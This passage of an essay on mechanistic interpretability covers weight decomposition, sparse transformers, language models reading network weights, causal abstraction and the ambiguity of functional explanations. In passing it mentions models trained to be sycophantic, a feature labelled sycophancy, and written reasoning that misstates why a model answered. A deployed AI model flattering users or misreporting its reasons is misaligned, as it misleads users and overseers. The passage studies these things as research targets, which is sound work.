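The method also found parts that span several attention heads. One head in the model's second attention layer looks like a "previous word head", because it mostly attends to the word just before the current one. In the decomposition, one pair of pieces directs attention to recent words in this head and several others at once. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the two, attention to recent words fell sharply, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. Someone who assumed that heads are the natural units would have described this computation as the work of one head, with some other heads doing something similar.

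The decomposition is still an imperfect copy of the model. With all the pieces active, its prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces active, the error rose to about 3, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. A short search for damaging combinations of "unimportant" pieces changed the output moderately, but a search eight times as long found combinations that wrecked it, so some of those pieces must matter.

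### What counts as the right pieces

The four requirements involve judgements that the weights don't settle. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is, and that the measure they use may not be the best. Sharkey told Filan he is undecided about whether a natural network has one true decomposition, or only a shortest and simplest description that people prefer for those reasons. He thinks even someone who had built a network from known parts could just be preferring their own explanation to a longer one.

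Testing a decomposition more strictly also changes the explanation of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the 67-million-weight model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that could produce this answer by themselves. Some carry what looks like a "female" attribute from "princess" to the next position, and the others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Running only these six pieces raises the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the other pieces are partly restored in the most damaging combination, the probability falls below 0.0005, because the six pieces do not suppress the computations that favour other words.

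A stricter search, which required the answer to survive such interference, returned 150 pieces. Of these, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown", but the pieces that carry the "female" attribute did not. Comparing the two graphs supports the label better than one graph could, but someone had to think of varying gender. The label is also incomplete, because one piece on this path is polysemantic and also responds to scientific text. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand all 150.

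A label can also be checked by using it to change the model. One piece was important where the model was about to complete an emoticon, and Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote what this piece adds so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked without any training, though with some side effects, so the label for this piece was accurate enough to guide the change. Conventional training on ten examples caused fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere, and training on 947 examples caused fewer in both places. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked an easy case.

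Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone cannot determine the right pieces, because a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and only some of them match what the model does with the activations it encounters. Their method therefore learns a dictionary of activations and a decomposition of the weights together, and ties each piece of the weights to one dictionary entry. It checks each matrix's decomposition against that matrix's own output instead of the whole model's, which makes the method practical for larger networks. They applied it to models up to Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, but in their main comparison they decomposed only one matrix per model.

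Cao and colleagues tested how coherent the pieces were by giving a language model four passages on which a piece was active and one passage from another piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. For pieces of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues also decomposed parts of the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, without giving their method any labels for the circuit's heads. They found pieces that match roles already named in earlier research, such as detecting a repeated name and copying the remaining one.

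*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for finding only the mechanisms that process a chosen subset of data. This is reasonable, since it takes much less computing than decomposing the whole model. But researchers must first choose the subset based on what interests them, and categories such as "questions about medicine" or "sentences with pronouns" are already concepts.

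### Training a network that is easier to divide

If an ordinary network is too tangled to divide, researchers can instead train one whose parts are separate from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has very few connections.

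They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it while everything else was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

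In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could trace the circuit without any data from the task.

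Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. Six of its components have 283 connections, and other components they left out of their account add 1,217. They expect this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. Even in a network built to be readable, knowing what a circuit is for still saves a lot of searching. They also chose the circuits that looked simplest to interpret, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

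The bracket explanation did make a new prediction. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers would have had little reason to run this test without the explanation, and the result supports the claim that the component measures nesting depth.

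Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. It was still difficult to train interpretable ones with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The larger worry is that a sparse network may do a task differently from the network people want to understand. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

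In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set nonzero weights in the layers of neurons to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs that might describe these places, such as "the previous word is a quotation mark". To test a program, they restored the weight only where the program applied, and then only where it didn't. Restoring the weight had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and the program could apply to no more than half of the text.

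When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required each description to hold reliably on new text, 15% of the sampled weights passed in the sparse code model from OpenAI and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. Only 1.5% passed in an ordinary model with the same architecture as the story model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. No person chose a behaviour beforehand, so this is about as close as anyone has come to an inspection without prior concepts. But the language model that wrote the descriptions as programs had learned about quotation marks and verbs of speech from human text, and most weights had no short description that passed. The programs were also meant only to describe when a weight matters, which can leave open what it contributes then.

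### Can a language model read the weights?

All these methods run the network on data. A more radical approach is to give a language model only the weights and ask what the network does. Takehi and colleagues at MIT tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra, without tools or a list of candidates, correctly named the game each of four small networks had learned to play. It failed in all four attempts to identify, from the weights alone, which language model had been trained to be sycophantic, or overly agreeable. With a tool for inspecting the models' attention, it chose correctly in three out of three pairs.

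Astra had more than bare numbers to work from when it succeeded with games. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that the prompts included labels for what each group of inputs represented, such as the player, moving objects or obstacles. Like the taste neurons in the fly model, these labels gave Astra known points from which to work inward.

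Size is another obstacle. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse with 3,457. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, since a reader who can see every weight may still be unable to work out what the weights do together. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model with three billion weights learned to work out a tiny transformer's output from the transformer's weights, but only when the training broke the calculation into explicit steps. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) therefore gives language models a calculator, to separate their ability to compute from their access to the weights.

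In November 2026, Ahmed tested whether a language model's descriptions of a neural network come from the network's weights or from the model's own training. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave the weights to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text. Claude had no tools, and the prompts did not name the dataset or its classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the dataset with about 90% confidence. It also found that the final layer's weights divide the ten outputs into two groups, which are the vehicles and the animals.

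Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't affect the network's accuracy. Claude found the two groups again in their new places. But it named the classes as if they were in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. All its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. Given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described photographs of animals and decided that the output for trees meant "frog".

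Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed did not test directly whether Claude could follow a signal through the network. Following one by hand through 125,000 weights may be too much for any reader in one reply, so the failures don't show that the information is missing. In these runs, Claude could extract real structure, such as which outputs belong together, while taking the names from somewhere else. The weights don't contain the word "truck", and the numbering of the outputs is only a convention. But a reader who already knew what a truck looks like could trace an output back to patterns of pixels and work out that it responds to trucks.

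## How can a functional description be tested, and is there only one that fits?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network that copes with new inputs contains structure that explains how it does so, and that researchers can extract this explanation instead of inventing one. A sceptic may suspect that researchers' labels don't come from the network's weights, just as Claude's label "frog" for the output that detects trees did not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, not just if it produces the same outputs.

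Causal abstraction is a theory of what such a match requires, and it supplies a test that a wrong description can fail.

### Adding three numbers

The researcher starts with a high-level model, which is a simple algorithm with named variables. A map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matched interventions give matched results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a condition that amounts to

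τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i)

where i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It could form a + b and then add c, or form b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the right total, so the network's outputs on ordinary inputs don't show which one it uses. Suppose a researcher thinks one site in the network, such as a neuron, may hold the intermediate sum. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7), and then patch the site's activation from the source run into the base run. If the site holds a + b, it now contains 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the base's c, and the output is 12. If the site holds b + c, it contains 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the base's a, and the output is 13.

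| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 13 | 17 |
| a + c | 13 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Only the second source distinguishes b + c from a + c, because in the first, a and b both go up by 3. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

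The researcher supplies the concept "a + b", but the network's behavior determines whether it fits. If the output stays at 6, both hypotheses about the site are wrong. However, the test can only check concepts that someone has already proposed. A researcher who had considered only a + b and b + c, and who used only the first source, would take an output of 13 as support for b + c even if the site held a + c.

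Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for saying that a component represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the component can be wrong. For example, a site that holds a + b is wrong after the patch, because it contains 9 although the base's a and b add up to 3. The output is then also too high by 6.

A network may also spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p = (a + b) + 3c, another holds q = (a + b) − c, and the output is (p + q)/2. Patching p alone gives 15 and patching q alone gives 7, so neither neuron holds a + b. But (p + 3q)/4 equals a + b, and (p − q)/4 equals c. Taking the value of (p + 3q)/4 from the source and the value of (p − q)/4 from the base makes p = 18 and q = 6, so the output is 12.

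A reversible recombination of activations like this one is called an alignment map. In large networks nobody can guess the right map, so researchers usually find it with distributed alignment search, which trains the map until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's. They also require the map to assign separate combinations of neurons to separate variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this requirement, matching outputs under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

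### Counting the explanations of a small network

More than one functional description can pass the same kind of test. Suppose a network has three hidden units that copy a, b and c, and an output that adds them. Patching the first two units together gives the output predicted by an algorithm that first adds a and b. Patching the last two together gives the output predicted by an algorithm that first adds b and c. Both algorithms are causal abstractions of this network, although it computes neither sum as an intermediate step.

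Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many descriptions pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, as the earlier networks of eight numbers do. The network was small enough that they could check an enormous number of candidate descriptions by computer.

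They first worked from the parts upward. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a low range and a high range. In the earlier network whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, for example, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A division between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a division between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only OR is consistent with the rest of that network, because if h₁ were AND, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would give the same pair of gate values but need different outputs. In the larger network, the 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each that passed this check, or more than 45,000 in all.

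Méloux and colleagues also started with algorithms, taking two for the task and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

The result held for other networks too. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

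These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a new circuit and the test for circuits used only ordinary inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where a stricter test helps. Two units, A and B, both copy a single input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit reproduces the behaviour without the other, so A alone, B alone, and the pair all pass the ordinary test. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied. But if each unit is turned on separately while the input is off, the output comes on both times, and only the circuit with both units predicts that.

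Stricter tests don't rule out every alternative, since the 159 matches had already passed intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all the explanations of this network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that the result might be different in language models, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

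### A map that can fit any algorithm

Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only linear alignment maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up, as in the example with p and q. The definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, in the sense of the test that patches in activations from other inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

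- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, as the second assumes, a sufficiently complicated map can recognise the input and look up the value that any variable of the algorithm should have. If every output has some activations that produce it, as the third assumes, the map can always supply activations that give the answer the algorithm requires after an intervention. The map then does the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with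 random starting weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. They admit that the third can fail in theory, but it seems to hold for language models in practice.

The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this checks each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the first layers well and the third layer badly, which would suggest that the network has finished checking the pairs by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it reached more than 80% accuracy even in an untrained network with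 random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose the recipient. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights, and also fitted it to trained models too small to do the task. The largest model had 410 million weights and began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was near-perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's.

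In the task with four items, Sutter and colleagues found one algorithm for which even non-linear maps stayed at about 50%. This algorithm copies the whole first item into a variable before doing anything else. They attribute the result to maps that were still not powerful enough. Geiger and colleagues point out how hard the search was, even though a suitable map had to exist.

### The rock that runs a program

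Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to say what makes a physical system a computer. An early answer was that a system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that almost anything passes this test. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first state as the program's first step, the second as the second, and so on, then by this test the rock runs the program.

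David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation's state has parts, and that a system that implements the computation must have corresponding parts with matching causal relations. These relations must cover what would have happened in other circumstances as well as what did happen. The labels on the rock don't specify what its fourth state would have been if part of its third had been different.

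Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, and the 2025 theorem revives the objection in a stronger form, as Geiger and colleagues observe. Under the theorem, a network matches every algorithm that gives the same outputs, even when their parts must match under interventions. The limit to algorithms with the same outputs makes the theorem narrower in one respect than the claim about the rock. It implies that one can describe a network that adds numbers as adding them in any order, but not that the network also plays chess.

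### Which maps should count?

The theorem no longer applies if researchers use only linear maps, and some evidence supports this restriction, since linear maps did poorly on untrained models. But researchers will then miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation and its position in the activation's size. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has been shown to take a non-linear form, but a search restricted to linear maps would be unlikely to find one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the entries that located variables in language models most accurately used non-linear methods. The models may store some variables non-linearly,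 or more flexible maps may just be easier to fit.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a network outputs u = a + b + c and also computes v = a + b − c, which it never uses. The average of u and v is a + b, and half their difference is c. Taking a + b from the source and c from the base sets u to 12, as if the network had computed a + b and then added c, even though deleting v would not change the output.

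Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found mismatches of this kind in language models. A parasite feature joins a direction that carries some information to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The researchers invented a rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). A linear map made Pythia-1B appear to follow this rule under interventions, although the model doesn't follow it without them.

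Sutter and colleagues' second case was more plausible than that feature. The eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an established benchmark includes the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, patching this variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Simple rotations of the activations did not reveal such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They also showed that they could make the information about carrying change the answer by amounts other than ten. The ablation isn't conclusive by itself, since other components may compensate, but together these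 results make it doubtful that the map had found a carry variable that the model itself uses.

Another constraint is that a map has to work on inputs that were not used to find it, which rules out maps that have only memorised the right answers. In the 2025 study, Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not occurred in training. The organisers of the competition likewise kept a hidden set of sentences with new names and objects. But the constraint is weaker than it sounds, because maps fitted to random models did work on new sentences with familiar names, and the false carry worked on additions held back for testing. Researchers also need a functional concept to decide which new inputs count as the same task. Changing the names seems fair if the description concerns people in general, but translating the sentences into Finnish may not be.

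One could also require the algorithm to be simple. Suppose a site holds a + b for every pair of inputs except 4 and 5, for which it holds 10. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better than plain addition does, and under that algorithm the 10 is not a mistake. To say that the network adds but sometimes makes mistakes, we have to prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this can be justified, for instance if a larger system treats the 10 as an error and tends to correct it.

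Because training corrects errors, one could define a component's role as the contribution for which training kept it, much as some accounts define function by natural selection. This would exclude every algorithm fitted to a network with random weights, because training kept nothing there. It would also exclude the false a + b in the network with u and v, because v never affected an output, so training could not have rewarded it. But a component's role would then depend on its history, and two networks with identical weights could differ in what their parts do. The history also often wouldn't settle what a component does. Training rewards correct totals, so it gives no reason to prefer a + b to b + c. And a component useful for something that never came up in training would have no function there, although patching could show that the network depends on it.

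Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build all of this into the definition. For them, a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe it in new variables, using some permitted class of maps, and then group those variables so that interventions on the system match interventions on the algorithm. They are willing to accept this definition even if any map is permitted, because we can use any map that meets the condition to control the system in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true statement of this kind explains something.

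They illustrate the difference with the task of comparing two pairs. One circuit checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. A second circuit works out the answer from all four items in one step. A suitable map turns the second circuit into the first, but then "change the result for the second pair" no longer means changing a number inside the circuit, and can mean replacing the rule by which a part works. Suppose the items were shapes and faces, and are now shapes and arrows. The first circuit only needs to recognise whether the arrows match, because its comparison step can stay the same. We have no such reason to expect the second circuit to succeed, so describing it as two separate checks is a poor guide to what it will do.

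This division is sensible, but it depends mostly on what "explains" means. Whether a map is acceptable now depends on whether we want to predict behaviour on new inputs, the effects of further training, or performance on a task whose limits are vague. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. A researcher who claims that a component holds a + b should therefore say which maps the search allowed and on which new inputs the claim has been checked.

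### Does working from the weights avoid the ambiguity?

The 85 perfect circuits in the small network passed their test before anyone had assigned a function, such as AND, to any neuron. The choice of which components to keep was already ambiguous, like the choice of dictionary entries in a sparse autoencoder. Bottom-up methods therefore face the same ambiguity once they select some parts of a network as the ones that matter.

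The complete list of weights avoids this problem, since each network has only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as a faithful interpretation of itself, but that this is not very useful. The list can also differ between networks that work in the same way. If we double the weights into h₁ and halve the weight out of it, every output of the network stays the same. The list has changed, but "h₁ measures the total" is as true as before.

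Experiments on language models suggest that functional descriptions can be more stable than lists of parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They drew the items from common or rare words and word pieces, and ran an automatic search for circuits three times under each of five conditions in five Pythia models. Judging by the 75 resulting circuits, the models seemed to handle common and rare items differently. But connections found with one kind of item also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patching activations between common and rare items also worked. The description "copies what followed the earlier occurrence" covered all the circuits,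 even though their lists of connections suggested several mechanisms.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests separated the two. They did not look for differences at the level of single positions or features, so specialisation could still exist there.

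Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families and found that alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

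Whether it is a problem that several descriptions fit depends on how they differ. In the network that copies a, b and c into separate units, the algorithms with a + b and b + c appear to conflict, and Méloux and colleagues would say they do. Patching the first unit alone gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and patching the third alone gives 1 + 2 + 7 = 10. These results show that the network holds each number separately, and both algorithms can be derived from that more detailed description. Neither algorithm was wrong about the effect of patching two units at once, but it would have been a mistake to infer from either that the network adds in a particular order.

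In other cases the descriptions predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, and researchers can test them by trying it. In a third kind of case, the descriptions predict the same results for every intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's terms or in Hamilton's, with different basic quantities and identical predictions. They suggest that someone who wants an explanation only to predict or control a network may not need a unique one. They think the present tests are too permissive for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network really uses.

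## Whose concepts should describe a network?

The expression "a + b" has a precise meaning, so a researcher who tests whether a component holds a + b knows what they are testing. Descriptions of language models often use words from psychology, which are much less precise. The name "attention head", for example, may suggest that the model concentrates on things as a person does. Even if researchers need functional concepts, the ones people use to describe each other may not be the right ones for a network.

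### Beliefs, goals and probabilities

One option is to keep the familiar words and state when they apply. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes doing this with propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", with a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability of 0.5.

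A sparse autoencoder provides a list of active concepts, but not how the model combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know the model's attitude towards it. A model that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this outcome as a goal.

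Chalmers defines generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, because many people would object that a network has no mind and so can't believe anything. Even a thermostat has these attitudes, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. Suppose it stores both numbers and runs the heater whenever the first is below the second. Raising the first number to 75 or lowering the second to 55 would switch the heater off, so this effect alone doesn't show which number is the goal.

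The conditions of information and use, which Geiger and colleagues also apply, help tell the two numbers apart. The first number follows the room's temperature, and the thermostat heats the room until the temperature matches the second number. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither condition is enough for a complete theory of what states represent.

His main challenge to the field is to build a thought logger, a program that takes a full description of an AI system's computation and lists the system's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log could be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The logger would therefore have to list only some attitudes,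 such as those active at the time.

Current methods supply only fragments of such a log. Causal tracing handles one fact at a time, which the researcher must choose in advance, and it applies to beliefs but not goals. Probes can read the positions of the pieces from a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers alter the network's activations to represent a white piece instead of a black one, it chooses moves that suit the altered board. But training a probe requires examples labeled with the right answers, and nobody has such labels for a model's goals.

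Autoencoders don't need such a list of propositions, but it is often unclear what kind of thing an entry in their dictionary stands for. Researchers labelled one entry for the model Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophancy". As Chalmers points out, a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the entry may reflect a habit rather than a thought. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is already in sentences, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer.

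Chalmers accepts that one could in principle predict everything a system does from its algorithm, and often better than from its attitudes. But he argues that such predictions would be hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations and would not give the system's reasons. The first objection is a matter of convenience, but the second is close to the role claim.

The proposal makes psychological claims about language models testable, but it doesn't show that the models have states that pass the tests. A state might carry information as a belief does and also drive behaviour as a goal does. Chalmers expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories.

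### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that new words are needed from the start because, in their view, people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. They cite research that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This suggests that human experts can learn concepts that are new to them.

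In their method, a neologism is literally a new word in a language model's vocabulary. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Hewitt and colleagues add a word w with an embedding of its own and put it into ordinary instructions, such as a request for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words in which w replaces "ensure". They pair each instruction x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and then adjust the embedding E to minimise

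average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where the loss L is lower when the model favours the preferred answer. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

They demonstrated this on Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked in the test instructions for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with the new word.

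A second word stood for variety. To train it, Hewitt and colleagues had a stronger model write several different answers to each instruction, and they marked each new answer as preferable to the one before it. They tested the word by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses have a 69% chance of including the right number. Without the word, Gemma mostly said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance, roughly what one would expect if it said only two of the nine numbers. With the word, its guesses were much more varied.

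Both of these words teach a human concept to the model. Interpretation requires teaching the model's concepts to humans, and only the third demonstration attempts this. Gemma scored its own answers, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores, so that it would mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When the prompt required answers to be "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when it required them to be "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. Training had not included the negated phrase, so Gemma was combining the new word with ordinary grammar.

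This is a modest result. To find out what Gemma's "good" meant, the researchers still had to read the answers and describe them in English, as effusive and rich in language. People can also use the word to control the model's behaviour without identifying the components that produce it.

Some researchers want an exhaustive map of a model's circuits and features. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this would not scale to large models, and that even the complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* did not make its nervous system intelligible. The worm is a weak example because its map lacks information that a network's files contain. Others want no abstraction at all. Hewitt and colleagues object that it is then unclear where to stop, since one could go on from the weights to the silicon and its atoms. That is true, but the weights are a less arbitrary place to stop than the atoms, because two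 computers made of different atoms can run the same network.

Others expect larger models to converge on human concepts by themselves. Hewitt and colleagues think superhuman systems will instead widen the gap.

The most damaging objection to their title is that existing words are enough when combined into longer descriptions. They largely concede this, but answer that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" can easily become part of "houseboat". This defends new words as a convenience, possibly a great one, but doesn't show that understanding is impossible without them.

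Hewitt and colleagues' better argument is that a familiar label encourages researchers to see what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from ours. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* draws a related distinction between the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron, and its content, which is what the neuron represents. Researchers use "feature" for both. The subscripted word identifies the vehicle without specifying its content, so researchers still have to find out how the machine's concept of sentiment differs from ours.

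### Categories inherited from psychology

In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), the neuroscientist György Buzsáki makes the more general complaint that neuroscientists borrow terms such as "attention", "memory" and "imagination", many of them far older than neuroscience, and look for the part of the brain behind each. The brain's own divisions need not match these terms. The hippocampus, for example, helps with both navigation and remembering events, which psychologists usually treat as separate subjects. Buzsáki would start with a brain mechanism, such as the sequences in which hippocampal neurons fire, and ask what it does for the animal.

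This reverses the order that Krakauer and colleagues recommend. They object to reusing behavioural words for neural data, whereas Buzsáki doubts that those words pick out the right things at all. If Buzsáki is right, the priority claim is false, and already having the established concepts may even be a handicap. The role claim would still hold, because describing what a firing sequence does for an animal requires a functional concept.

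Others care less about where a concept comes from. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) treat concepts as tools and judge them by whether they help researchers describe, classify, explain or predict. They say a successful new concept should be anchored, meaning that it picks out a measurable property that matters for the researchers' goal, and open-ended, so that others can apply it in new settings.

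Haueis and Margulies's main example is the "default mode network", brain regions that become less active during many tasks and whose activity rises and falls together at rest. Researchers originally defined the "default mode" by the balance between blood flow and oxygen use. At rest, that balance is roughly the same throughout the brain, so it doesn't distinguish these regions from others or show what they contribute to thinking. The concept therefore lacked an anchor for researchers interested in cognition. It was still very productive, and others have used it to study mind-wandering, autobiographical memory and Alzheimer's disease. Haueis and Margulies think the vagueness helped because it let researchers pursue several ideas about what the regions do. They believe the concept should eventually acquire an anchor, and suggest that the network processes the information least directly tied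 to the senses.

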